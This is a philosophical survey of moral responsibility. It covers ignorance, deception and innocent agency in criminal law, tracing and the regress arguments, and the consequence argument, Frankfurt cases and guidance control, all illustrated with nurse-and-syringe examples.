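A lie can leave someone unaware of what she is doing without making her mistake reasonable. Suppose a stranger in the corridor hands the nurse an unmarked syringe and says that the doctor wants the patient in the end bed to have it immediately. If she does as he asks, he has deceived her as completely as the man who swapped the vial. But she was reckless to believe him, and she is at least partly to blame for what happens. His guilt for the murder does not reduce hers, because blame is not a fixed quantity that they have to share.

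How carefully a person has to check depends on what could go wrong. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy train station. One juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, and the other juggles glass vials of mustard gas. The chance of a drop is the same, but the second juggler has to take that risk far more seriously. Similarly, a nurse about to inject a powerful drug has to check more than a nurse handing out vitamins.

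The nurse with the swapped vial would have just as good an excuse if a jammed machine had mislabelled it. But deceived people often have a better excuse than people who made a mistake by themselves. A careful nurse may notice a machine's errors, such as a crooked label or a liquid of the wrong colour, whereas a deceiver can find out what nurses check and make sure that it looks right. The deceived nurse also has a grievance, because the deceiver used her to do something she would have refused to do. He can be blamed for the death even though she is innocent.

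### Innocent agents

Criminal lawyers call someone who is deceived into doing harm an innocent agent, and treat the deceiver as if he had performed the act himself. A standard example is *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840. A woman who wanted her baby dead had boarded him with a nurse. She gave the nurse some laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need medicine and put the bottle away. Later the nurse's young son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose.

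The jury convicted the mother of murder. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael*, a summary of the case, the nurse's son was an "involuntary agent", so it was as if the mother had given the poison herself. It made no difference that she had planned for the nurse to do it. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate a little and gave the rest to their daughter, whom he had not meant to harm. The court held that he had murdered the child and that his wife, who knew nothing about the poison, was innocent.

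Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, thinks this doctrine has much less legal authority than textbooks suggest. He explains it as a way around an old rule that courts could convict someone of helping with a crime only if they could also have convicted someone else of committing it. If a man tricked a nurse into unknowingly giving a patient poison, courts couldn't convict her, so under the old rule they couldn't convict him as her accomplice. They avoided this result by saying that he had killed the patient himself.

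Alldridge would prefer courts to say that the innocent person did something wrongful but has a personal excuse, and that the deceiver is guilty of bringing about that wrongful act. The 1970s English case of *Cogan and Leak* shows why the wording matters. Leak led a drunken friend to believe that Leak's wife consented to sex with the friend, when she did not. The court upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting rape, because his wife had been raped and he had procured it. It added that he could also have been charged as the principal offender. The law at that time presumed that a wife living with her husband consented to sex with him, but the court said this presumption did not apply to a husband who procured someone else to do the physical act. Alldridge objects that such a charge would have had to allege that Leak himself had sex with his wife without her consent. That did not happen,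 and it would not have been a crime at the time. If the law instead treats the friend's act as wrongful but excused, it can convict Leak as an accessory to it.

This version also describes the deceived nurse better. She killed a man but has an excuse for it, and she is not a mere instrument like the syringe. She will probably be horrified and want to explain herself to his family, which would make little sense if the killing were entirely somebody else's act.

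The doctrine of innocent agency probably does not cover threats. Alldridge reads *R v Howe*, a 1987 House of Lords decision, as suggesting that someone who forces another person to commit a crime under duress does not act through an innocent agent. Unlike the deceived nurse, the nurse at gunpoint knows what she is doing and makes a decision about whether the patient should die, even if she has a good excuse.

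### Half the truth

A deceived person often still has mostly true beliefs about what she is doing. Suppose a doctor tells a nurse that a vial contains a strong sedative and asks her to give it to a patient who keeps complaining. She knows he doesn't need it, but she gives it to him because she wants a quiet night. The doctor has lied, and the drug kills the patient. The lie excuses her, at least in part, for the killing, but not for drugging a man for her own convenience, because she knew she was doing that. Whether she is also partly to blame for his death depends on how accurately a person must foresee the harm she causes.

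It can be hard to decide whether not knowing a fact changes what a person is doing. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) raises this problem about a victim's decision. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. Field had posed as his loving partner. In 2019 a jury convicted Field of murder, on the basis that he had been present and had given Farquhar drink, the sedative or both, or had smothered him. Farquhar knowingly chose to drink the whisky, but he did not know that Field wanted him to die.

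English law normally treats a victim's own act as the sole cause of his death if that act was "free, deliberate and informed". The trial judge told the jury that they could still find that giving Farquhar the whisky was a cause of his death, unless he knew that Field intended it to kill him. The court approved this direction when it first considered the case, in 2021, and compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose friend promises to help him if he gets into trouble but secretly intends to let him drown. The swimmer knows all about the water, but he does not understand how dangerous the swim is because he does not know what his friend intends.

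Academic critics, including the law professor A. P. Simester, say this reasoning abandons the rule that people are responsible for their own informed choices. In 2026 the Court of Appeal considered whether a companion's undisclosed intention could make Farquhar's decision to drink legally involuntary. The comparison with the swimmer suggests that a hidden intention matters morally when it changes the risk, as it does if the victim is relying on his companion to call an ambulance. If the companion would have acted the same way without malice, it is much harder to say that the drinker did not know what he was doing.

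### The person who would have done it anyway

In a case Timpe retells from Thomas Aquinas, Tamler plans to kill his enemy Dan with a bow and arrow and goes to the woods to practise. He shoots at what he takes to be a deer in the undergrowth, but it is Dan, and Tamler is delighted. Timpe holds that Tamler's ignorance does not excuse him, because he would have shot even if he had known it was Dan.

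Aristotle would have said that Tamler, who has no regrets, acted "not voluntarily" but not quite involuntarily either. This seems closer to the truth. Tamler shot because he thought he saw a deer, as a hunter with no enemies might have done, and his hatred of Dan had nothing to do with that shot. We can blame him for the hatred and for the murder he was planning, but blaming him for the killing means blaming him for what he would have done in a different situation. Similarly, a nurse who loathed her patient and was thrilled to learn that someone had swapped the vial would be a nasty person but not a murderer.

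### Ignorance that is the person's own fault

Suppose the hospital pharmacy had emailed every nurse that morning to say that someone had tampered with the vials, and the nurse had deleted the email without reading it. The label would still have deceived her, but she could easily have found out about the tampering, and most people would blame her to some extent for the patient's death.

The usual explanation is that the nurse's ignorance is culpable. She did not know that she was poisoning anyone when she gave the injection, so we trace her blame back to when she deleted the email. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier act, in which someone fails to improve her knowledge or makes it worse, a "benighting act". Philosophers also use tracing for failures of control. A driver may be too drunk to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but we can trace his blame back to his drinking, which he was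 able to control.

Vargas argues that tracing works less often than philosophers assume. It works only if the person could have foreseen the later outcome, at least roughly, at the earlier time. Vargas describes Jeff, a rude middle manager who lays off his employees in a humiliating way without noticing he is doing anything wrong. Jeff deliberately became like this at fifteen because he had noticed that unpleasant boys were popular with girls. We want to blame him for how he treats his employees, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that his plan for getting girlfriends would one day affect how he laid people off.

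Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee anything so specific. He could have foreseen that, if he became a jerk, he would treat some people badly. Timpe supports their reply with a more detailed account of what a person must believe about the later effects of an act. This works for Jeff, but a person can foresee almost anything if the description is vague enough, and tracing then does little to help us judge how much blame Jeff deserves for this particular cruelty.

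Another of Vargas's cases is harder to answer. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, freezes in terror when an alligator attacks her two-year-old son, and it kills him. She had known for years that she was afraid of such animals and could have had therapy, but at that time she had no plans to have children. Fischer and Tognazzini trace her responsibility to her failure to find out about dangerous animals in Florida before the trip. Timpe says that she was culpably ignorant of the danger. But she never thought about alligators, so we need to know what made that ignorance culpable, and tracing it to another act raises the same question about that act. Timpe acknowledges the danger of circularity. He suggests that ignorance might be culpable only if most people in similar circumstances would have known, a condition that does not depend on the person's past.

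### The regress

Zimmerman, and later Rosen, turned this question into an argument that most ordinary blame is unjustified. It begins with premises that many people would accept. Applied to the nurse who deleted the email, it goes like this:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. The nurse is to blame for the poisoning only if it is her fault that she did not know about the tampering.
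2. People cannot simply decide what to believe. The nurse can be to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did, or failed to do, that led to it, such as deleting the email.
3. The same rule applies to deleting the email. If she thought there was nothing wrong with deleting it, because she took it for another notice about parking, then she is to blame only if she is to blame for thinking so.
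4. That mistake in turn is her fault only if it came from some still earlier failure, and the same question arises about that failure.
5. The search can end in blame only when it reaches something that she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not do it.

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*. The conclusion is that every blameworthy act is either akratic or results from an earlier akratic act, so the nurse is blameless if she has never knowingly neglected her duty to stay informed.

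Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, applies the argument to moral ignorance as well as factual ignorance. A slaveholder who sincerely believed that slavery was permissible would be to blame for beating a slave only if he were to blame for that belief, and he might not be if nobody he met had ever given him a reason to doubt it. Rosen tentatively extends the principle to ignorance of what one has most reason to do. A man who admits that fraud is immoral but thinks only fools let morality stop them making money does not act against his better judgement when he commits fraud. He could therefore be blameless, even though someone who commits the same fraud and hates himself for it is to blame.

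None of this implies that fraud or slavery is permissible. Rosen (1999) explains in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* that the sceptic can agree that much of what we do is wrong and deny only that we are to blame for it. Accepting the argument would still require a huge change in how people treat each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* mentions the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. Under this argument, any policeman who did not know that this was wrong is not to blame, unless his ignorance came from an earlier failure that he recognised as wrong.

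Rosen adds that we can never confidently identify a case of akrasia. When people give in to temptation, they often talk themselves into thinking that what they are doing is all right, and from the outside this looks the same as doing what they know is wrong. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, considers this the weakest step. He says that while eating a large bowl of ice cream, he often knows perfectly well that he shouldn't be. People sometimes feel guilty during the act, which is good but fallible evidence that they still believe it is wrong. Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, also rejects Rosen's sceptical conclusion, but grants that blame requires akrasia somewhere in an act's history. Even if we can recognise akrasia, it may be rare. Zimmerman and Levy think people seldom decide to stay ignorant while believing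 that they shouldn't.

### Does blame need a knowing wrong?

The most modest response is to relax the demand for conscious belief. In Haji's example, Tara knows that she shouldn't get drunk, but she orders a third gin and tonic without thinking about it. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Alexander Guerrero argues that being unsure can also be enough for blame, since someone who suspects that an act may be seriously wrong has a reason to hold back. These changes allow us to blame many more people, but not the nurse if she had no suspicion, conscious or otherwise, that the email mattered.

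FitzPatrick rejects the claim that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person knowingly committed. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who ruins people and believes his aggressive methods are permissible. Potter has never knowingly avoided the truth about himself. But he is intelligent, he lives in a society where he could easily hear other views, and he has dismissed criticism out of arrogance. FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable when a person could reasonably have been expected to do better, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed because of vices such as laziness, dogmatism or contempt.

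Levy answers that this expectation is not reasonable. Potter believes the criticism deserves to be dismissed, so he could correct himself only by accident, and we cannot reasonably expect people to do what they see no reason to do. This objection is serious, but it has the odd consequence that a man so arrogant that he never wonders whether his critics are right has a better excuse than a slightly arrogant man who sometimes does. FitzPatrick avoids this consequence and can still excuse someone like JoJo, the dictator's son, if he grew up with no real opportunity to learn better. But FitzPatrick has to explain why Potter is to blame for acting on his vices if he did not recognise them as vices.

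Elizabeth Harman thinks it is a mistake to search for the origin of Potter's ignorance. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), she argues against the conclusion that wrongdoers who do not know they are doing wrong are usually blameless. She holds that a person who knows what he is doing to others, and does it because he does not care enough about them, is blameworthy whatever he believes about morality. His false moral belief may itself be blameworthy, since it can be another sign that he cares too little. Her view is close to that of the attributionists, who would blame JoJo for judging that his prisoners' pain does not matter.

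Her view makes sense of how people react to ordinary selfishness. Björnsson's *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism* describes Vera, who knows that a vase might be standing outside a museum door but thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it, because it is not her problem if the museum leaves fragile things there. At first glance, we blame Vera *because* she sees things this way, and it would be strange to excuse her for being sincere. Rosen objects that it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes that she has no compelling moral reason to act differently. This is the argument from fairness again, and attributionists such as Talbert reject it here as they do in JoJo's case.

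But Harman's answer does not cover factual ignorance. She agrees that a person has to know what she is doing before her act can show how little she cares, so the nurse with the swapped vial has a complete excuse. It is less clear what Harman should say about the nurse who deleted the email. Deleting it shows a lack of concern if the nurse did it because she couldn't be bothered with patient safety, but it may not if she is conscientious and was tired.

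George Sher defends blame even in cases like the tired nurse's. In his best-known example, a mother called Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school, which normally takes only a few minutes. This time, a complicated dispute about a punishment keeps her there for hours, and she forgets about the dog. When she gets back, it is unconscious from the heat. Alessandra seems to be to blame, even though she never decided to neglect the dog, bears it no ill will, and does not seem to have been wrong to leave it in the van for a few minutes.

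Sher concludes that a person can be blameworthy without being aware of what she was doing, if she should have realised it, was able to, and failed to because of features of her own mind. These features need not be faults. Alessandra forgot the dog partly because she was worried about her children, but Sher still attributes the failure to her as a whole person.

Critics doubt that this is enough. Everything a person does has causes in her psychology, even stammering and making typing errors, and we do not usually blame her for those. Levy argues that remembering is not under our control in the relevant way. Alessandra could not have decided to remember the dog, because she would already have had to be thinking of it to make that decision. He and Talbert suspect that we blame people like her because we see the terrible result and wrongly infer that they did not care. Samuel Murray and colleagues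 found evidence against this explanation when they tested how people judge cases of forgetting. Participants' judgements depended mainly on whether the person had had a good opportunity to remember, and less on how much she seemed to care.

This evidence shows that the ordinary idea of blame is broader than Zimmerman and Rosen allow, though what people ordinarily think could be wrong. Still, Alessandra seems to deserve only a limited kind of blame. Her children could reasonably be angry with her, and she ought to feel guilty and apologise, but it would be wrong to treat her like someone who had left the dog there to suffer. Much the same is true of the nurse who was too tired to read the email. The nurse who received no warning is not to blame on Sher's account, which requires that she could have realised the truth from the evidence she had, because the vial was labelled as safe.

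## The ability to have acted otherwise

The nurse at gunpoint knows what is in the syringe and what it will do, but she would say that she had no choice. People accept this excuse for small things too, such as missing a meeting because the train broke down. The idea behind it is that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done something else. Philosophers call this the principle of alternative possibilities.

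The principle seems obvious because of how blame works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* points out that when we blame someone, we compare what she did with other things we believe she could have done, and that it seems irrational to keep criticising her for not doing one of them if we learn that she couldn't. The principle also follows from two plausible claims: that a person is to blame only if she ought to have acted differently, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

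Vihvelin notes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that until 1969, both sides of the debate about determinism took the principle for granted. They disagreed about whether a person could ever have done otherwise if determinism is true. If the principle is correct and nobody could ever have done otherwise, nobody is responsible for anything.

### Force, compulsion and duress

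People say "I had no choice" in different situations. If an intruder uses a nurse's hand to push the plunger of a syringe, she does nothing herself. A nurse acting from compulsion does act, but no reason she can think of will stop her. A nurse at gunpoint also acts, and she could have put the syringe down. Her excuse is duress, meaning that someone threatened her to make her do it.

Someone who gives in to a threat could have refused, so the principle of alternative possibilities does not excuse her. If she is excused, the better explanation is that refusing would have required a greater sacrifice than we can fairly demand. This explains why the excuse depends on how serious both the threat and the act are. A threat to slash her tyres would not excuse her for killing someone else, but a threat to kill her would excuse her for stealing morphine. She could refuse in both cases, so the difference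 must lie in how much we can fairly demand of her.

A threat can also frighten someone so badly that she stops thinking, and then duress turns into something like compulsion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* summarises Frankfurt's cases of three men called Jones, each of whom has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The first Jones doesn't care about threats and acts on his earlier decision. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts only because of the threat. Frankfurt held that he could not have done otherwise and is not responsible. The third would have given in to the threat, but he still acts for his original reasons. Frankfurt thought he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. If the greedy nurse had been about to inject the poison for money when the gunman burst in, she could use his threat as an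 excuse only if it affected what she did.

Criminal law treats duress as partly a question of what we can expect of people. The American Model Penal Code allows the defence if "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist the threat. Although this test is phrased in terms of inability, it depends on how much firmness the law may reasonably require. The Code does not exclude murder, so a jury could acquit the nurse. An English jury could not, because in *R v Howe* the House of Lords held that duress is never a defence to murder. Lord Hailsham said that the law may expect an ordinary person to be capable of heroism when the alternative is taking an innocent life. Aristotle was equally strict about certain acts. But we can believe that the nurse ought to have refused and still find it hard to blame her much for failing to be heroic.

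### The consequence argument

All this assumes that people usually have alternatives. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known attempt to prove that nobody has any if determinism is true. It is a precise version of the incompatibilist idea that neither the remote past nor the laws of nature are up to us.

Van Inwagen stated one version of it in symbols. He wrote N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". He used two rules:

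- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about a logical necessity, such as whether triangles have three sides.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any true statement, such as "the greedy nurse gave the injection".

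| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H ∧ L) → P) | Determinism: the past and the laws together entail everything that happens |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Line 1, rearranged by ordinary logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Line 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NH | Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | NL | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature |
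| 7 | NP | Lines 5 and 6, and Beta |

If this seven-line argument is sound, the greedy nurse had no choice about giving the injection, and by the same reasoning, no one has ever had a choice about anything they did.

The operator N lets van Inwagen avoid a well-known fallacy. It is logically necessary that if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow. But even if it will rain, it does not follow that the rain is logically necessary. Similarly, the nurse's act is not logically necessary, because the past and the laws could have been different. Van Inwagen assumes only that nobody had a choice about the past or the laws, and he needs Beta to conclude that nobody had a choice about the act.

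In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. Together with Alpha, it implies that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, explains their counterexample. Sally could have tossed a fair coin but didn't, so it landed neither heads nor tails. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But Sally had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

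Van Inwagen accepted this objection and changed the meaning of N. In his new version, nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, *p* *might* be false. Sally could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so in this sense she did have a choice about each outcome. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the old meaning and replaced Beta with a more cautious rule: from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. Their argument has only three lines:

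1. N(H ∧ L): nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together.
2. □((H ∧ L) → P): determinism.
3. NP: from lines 1 and 2.

The coin example is not a problem here, since the argument never combines two separate claims about what people have no choice about. But it is still hard to say exactly what having no choice means. One popular reading is that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, *p* *would* be false, and the cautious rule is valid on this reading. Waldrop argues that this reading conflicts with widely accepted principles about "if" statements. Suppose Sally tosses the coin and it lands heads. Those principles then imply that if she tossed it, it would land heads. On the popular reading, this means she had a choice about whether it landed heads, but tossing a coin doesn't give anyone that kind of control. Defenders of the consequence argument therefore need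 either another reading or a different logic, though this does not refute the argument.

David Lewis made a more fundamental objection. Suppose that determinism is true and that the greedy nurse was able to put the syringe down. If she had done so, either the past or the laws would have been different. This makes it sound as if she must be able to change history or break the laws of nature, which is absurd. Lewis replied that this confuses two abilities:

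- She could do something such that, if she did it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- She could do something that would *cause* the past or the laws to be different.

Only the second ability is incredible, and a compatibilist needs only the first. On Lewis's view, if the nurse had put the syringe down, history would have been the same until shortly before her decision. The laws would then have been very slightly different, just enough to let events take another course. Since this divergence would have come before her decision, she wouldn't have caused it. Some philosophers prefer to say that the laws would have been the same and the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang, a difference she wouldn't have caused either.

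Lewis's reply shows that compatibilists need not believe in magical powers. But it is still hard to believe that anyone can do something that would require a different past or different laws, even if they wouldn't cause the difference. In *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action in a deterministic world requires an ability to perform miracles. She also argues that Lewis cannot rule out such an ability, given his view of laws. She thinks compatibilists can solve this problem by explaining abilities in terms of what people would do under certain conditions.

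### What "could have" means

Earlier compatibilists gave a simple explanation of this kind, on which "she could have put the syringe down" means that she would have put it down if she had chosen to. This can be true of the greedy nurse even if determinism is true. The explanation also gives a reason to reject Beta, because she would have succeeded if she had tried to put the syringe down, even though she would have failed if she had tried to change the past or the laws.

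The compelled nurse is a counterexample to this analysis. She would have stopped if she had chosen to, since her hands work normally. But her illness prevents her from choosing to stop, so she couldn't have done otherwise. We could require that she was also able to choose differently, but then we have to explain that ability, and the same problem arises. The analysis can also wrongly imply that someone lacked an ability. J. L. Austin imagined a golfer who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. He may be right, even though he tried and failed.

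Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith have offered more sophisticated accounts, which compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. Suppose a sorcerer will make a wine glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is still fragile, because the glass itself has not changed yet. Fragility therefore cannot be defined simply as "it would break if struck", but nobody concludes that fragility is mysterious or that determinism would rule it out. On Vihvelin's account, a person is able to do something if she has some feature that would lead her to succeed in a suitable proportion of cases in which she tried and kept that feature. The golfer meets this condition even though he missed. Being able to choose for reasons is a bundle of such dispositions, including dispositions to notice and weigh reasons. Determinism does not damage these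 dispositions, although compulsion does.

Critics reply that people can have an ability they are in no position to use. A good swimmer chained to a dock still knows how to swim, but we can't blame her for not saving a drowning child. Defenders of the dispositional view can add that the person must also have an opportunity, which the swimmer lacks and the greedy nurse has. An incompatibilist will say that the past and the laws of nature deprive the nurse of her opportunity as surely as a chain would. This seems to stretch the word "opportunity", since the chain would hold the swimmer back if she tried to get away, and nothing similar would stop the nurse if she tried to put the syringe down.

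What people can do also depends on which facts we hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a native Estonian speaker who says that she can speak Finnish, because she could learn it quickly, but also that she can't, so nobody should take her to Finland as an interpreter. Perhaps compatibilists hold fixed only the facts about a person and her surroundings, while incompatibilists hold fixed the entire past, in which case both could be right. Van Inwagen rejects this reconciliation. He says that both sides use "can" in the sense people ordinarily use when deciding what to do, and that one side is wrong.

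In Christian List's theory, people have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. He thinks free will requires that someone acts intentionally, has alternatives to choose from, and causes her acts through her intentions. Psychology describes a person by what she believes and wants, not by the position of every particle in her brain, so many physical states could underlie the same psychological state. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to give an injection, and her state of mind could correspond to either of two physical states. The laws of physics lead from one to her giving the injection and from the other to her putting the syringe down. Her state of mind therefore has two possible futures, even though each physical state has only one. List argues that "could have done otherwise" is a claim about agents, so we should assess it by what is possible at the psychological level.

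List has a good reason to take this level seriously, since we could not explain what people do without mentioning their beliefs and intentions. But the nurse's brain was in only one of the two physical states, and that state led to the injection. An incompatibilist can therefore repeat the consequence argument, starting from physical facts and ending with a fact about the nurse's act. List has to say that this argument illegitimately mixes two levels of description. His critics think the argument shows that the second possibility was never open to her.

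It is also unclear how much it would help if determinism were false. If nothing settled in advance whether the nurse would give the injection, her decision could seem as far outside her control as the spin of a roulette wheel in her brain. Robert Kane replies that her reasons can cause her decision without making it inevitable. His reply makes the decision look less random, but it doesn't give her control over where those reasons come from.

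### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt avoided many of these problems by arguing that responsibility does not require alternatives. John Locke had already described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he is glad to see and stays there willingly. The man couldn't have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. Frankfurt wanted a case in which even the decision to stay was unavoidable.

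In Frankfurt's case, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make sure he decides to do it. He might use a threat, a potion or hypnosis, or control Jones's brain directly. Frankfurt invited readers to imagine whatever method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

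Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had stayed at home. Frankfurt concluded that the principle of alternative possibilities is false. He thought people accept it because, in ordinary cases, whatever removes someone's alternatives also makes him act. Black removes Jones's alternatives without making him do anything. Frankfurt suggested that a person is excused if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise, which excuses the compelled nurse but not Jones.

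Defenders of the principle first pointed out that Jones still has a small alternative. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explain that Black's device has to detect some earlier sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have shown a different sign. Fischer calls this a mere "flicker of freedom". If the sign is an involuntary blush, it is hard to see how being able to blush differently could make Jones responsible for a murder.

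Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more serious objection, a dilemma about the sign. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something has already determined his decision, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could show the sign and then change his mind before Black can stop him, so he could have done otherwise. Either way, the case should not persuade anyone who thinks responsibility requires undetermined alternatives.

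Fischer accepts that the case may have to be deterministic but thinks it still suggests that losing alternatives does not *by itself* remove responsibility. An incompatibilist would then need another reason to think that determinism rules out responsibility. This defence is reasonable, but it reduces the case to one step in a longer argument.

Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to repair the case by removing the sign. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide at one o'clock to steal Ann's car, unless he decides at exactly that moment, on his own, to steal it. The process does not respond to what Bob is thinking. His own deliberation is undetermined, and at one o'clock it leads him to decide to steal the car. Bob apparently made his own decision, although he would have decided to steal the car at one o'clock whatever happened. Critics find it unclear how his own deliberation,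 rather than Black's process, produces the decision when both finish together. They also suspect that if Black's process blocks every other decision, it determines this one after all. Mele and Robb can answer that preventing every other decision is different from causing the one that remains.

Derk Pereboom keeps the sign but makes it a sign of something Jones would have to do before he could decide differently. In his example, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction he knows is illegal. Because of his psychology, Joe could decide not to cheat only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He can give them this attention if he wants to, but even then he would be free to decide either way. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if it detects that much attention. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention. He decides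 on his own to cheat, and the device does nothing.

This avoids the dilemma, since nothing determines Joe's actual decision and he cannot decide otherwise without first triggering the device. Philosophers call such examples buffer cases, because the person must go through an intermediate stage before he has a real alternative. *Black the Libertarian* discusses them using a version of Black who accepts that Jones's will is undetermined and plans accordingly.

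But Joe could have paid more attention to morality. If he had, the device would have made him cheat, and he would not have been to blame. Pereboom replies that Joe had no idea that thinking about morality would free him from blame, so this possibility can't explain why he is blameworthy. I find this only partly convincing, because someone about to cheat *ought* to think about whether it is wrong, and Joe could have done that. Perhaps he is to blame for cheating only because he could have thought about whether it was wrong.

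Pereboom still thinks determinism threatens responsibility, because it would mean that the ultimate sources of our acts lie outside us. In 2006, Frankfurt said that his main point had been that making an act unavoidable is not the same as bringing it about. This point holds even if no version of his case is perfect, and it drew philosophers' attention to how acts actually come about.

### Guidance control

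Fischer and Ravizza developed the most influential theory of this kind. They distinguish *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, from *guidance control*, which does not. For example, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and the car goes right because she steers it that way. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have taken over and turned right. She has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go anywhere else.

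A person has guidance control over an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call such a process a mechanism. To test whether it responds to reasons, they ask what would have happened if the same mechanism had operated but the reasons had been different. Jones acted on ordinary deliberation, so to test it we should imagine that Black is absent and that Jones has, say, an excellent reason not to kill his victim. Black must be absent since his controlling Jones's brain would be a different mechanism.

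The theory needs a standard for how responsive the mechanism must be. If it had to recognise and follow every good reason, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible. But if responding to one reason were enough, however strange the reason, a madman who would spare his victims only if they wore green hats could count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the mechanism to recognise an understandable pattern of reasons (receptivity), but to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation (reactivity). They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any of them, even if it usually doesn't.

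Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control allows them to hold weak-willed people responsible, but it may also count too many others as responsible. Mele describes a man with agoraphobia who hasn't left home for years. He stays in even on his daughter's wedding day, though he would go outside if the house were on fire. He recognises that the wedding is a good reason to go out, and he can react to a fire, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet most people would not blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire would give him extra energy, so that he would be acting from a different mechanism. But they need some independent way to tell mechanisms apart, or they can get whatever answer they want. Other philosophers require a person to be reactive to a wider range of reasons, and allow responsibility to come in degrees.

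The theory handles duress rather well. The nurse at gunpoint has guidance control, because she weighs her reasons, acts on them, and would put the syringe down if the gunman left. Fischer and Ravizza can say that she is responsible for her action but not blameworthy for it, because the consequences of refusing were so terrible. The brainwashed nurse may also respond to reasons, so any difference in responsibility between her and the greedy nurse has to come from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own.

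### Blame, praise and omissions

Wolf and Dana Nelkin think that alternatives matter for blame but not for praise. Suppose a nurse saves a choking patient, and she is so kind that she could not have brought herself to walk past. Nobody would think less of her for that. But it seems unfair to blame a nurse who is unable to do the right thing. Wolf and Nelkin explain both judgements with one requirement, that a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. The kind nurse has this ability, because she is using it. Someone who acts badly has it only if she could have acted better.

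On this view, determinism would not threaten praise, and it would threaten blame only if it took away people's ability to do better. The obvious objection is that Jones seems blameworthy for a murder he couldn't avoid. Nelkin replies that Jones keeps the relevant ability because Black never actually interferes with it. Her view therefore depends, like Vihvelin's, on the idea that someone can have an ability even when something would prevent them from using it.

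Failures to act provide some support for Wolf and Nelkin. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother saving her. He does not know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. John is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not saving the child, since he could not have. If so, alternatives matter here in a way that they don't for Jones. One explanation is that John's decision made no difference to whether the child was saved, whereas Jones's decision did lead to his victim's death.

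### What non-philosophers say

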